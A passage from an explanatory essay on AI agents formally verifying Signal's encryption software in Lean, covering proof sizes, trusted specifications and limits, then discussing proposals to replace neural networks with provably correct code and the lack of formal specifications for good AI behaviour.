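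Google DeepMind showed in November 2026 that its AlphaProof Code system could write such proofs for the software that encrypts messages in Signal, a private messaging app. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models together turned Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then proved in Lean that the software satisfies these statements. The project took four weeks. As a test, the researchers put back two bugs that Signal had already fixed, and the system proved that both altered versions were insecure.

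The agents worked on the compiled program, the instructions that a processor carries out, so they also had to describe the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the encryption and 5.3 million on proving that the instructions match it. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. An expert reading 100 lines an hour could read those in about 260 hours. The proofs would take her more than 30 years of full-time work, but Lean checks them.

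The verification covers only part of the app and assumes that the most basic encryption routines are correct. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind thinks the method needs more development before it can handle very large programs. Ammann expects people to focus on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and the division of labour on Signal fits her forecast.

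This work suggests a way to get designed systems from grown ones. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could write ordinary software to replace a neural network, or extract the method a network has learned and turn it into code, with a proof in either case. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the program, and they could ask for a program with separable parts. But Signal's experts could say what they wanted because cryptographers had spent decades working out exact definitions of secrecy and authentication. Nobody has comparable definitions for good advice, or for an intelligent system that can learn about anything and still do what people want. An AI might propose some, but people would have to understand them well enough to decide whether to accept them.
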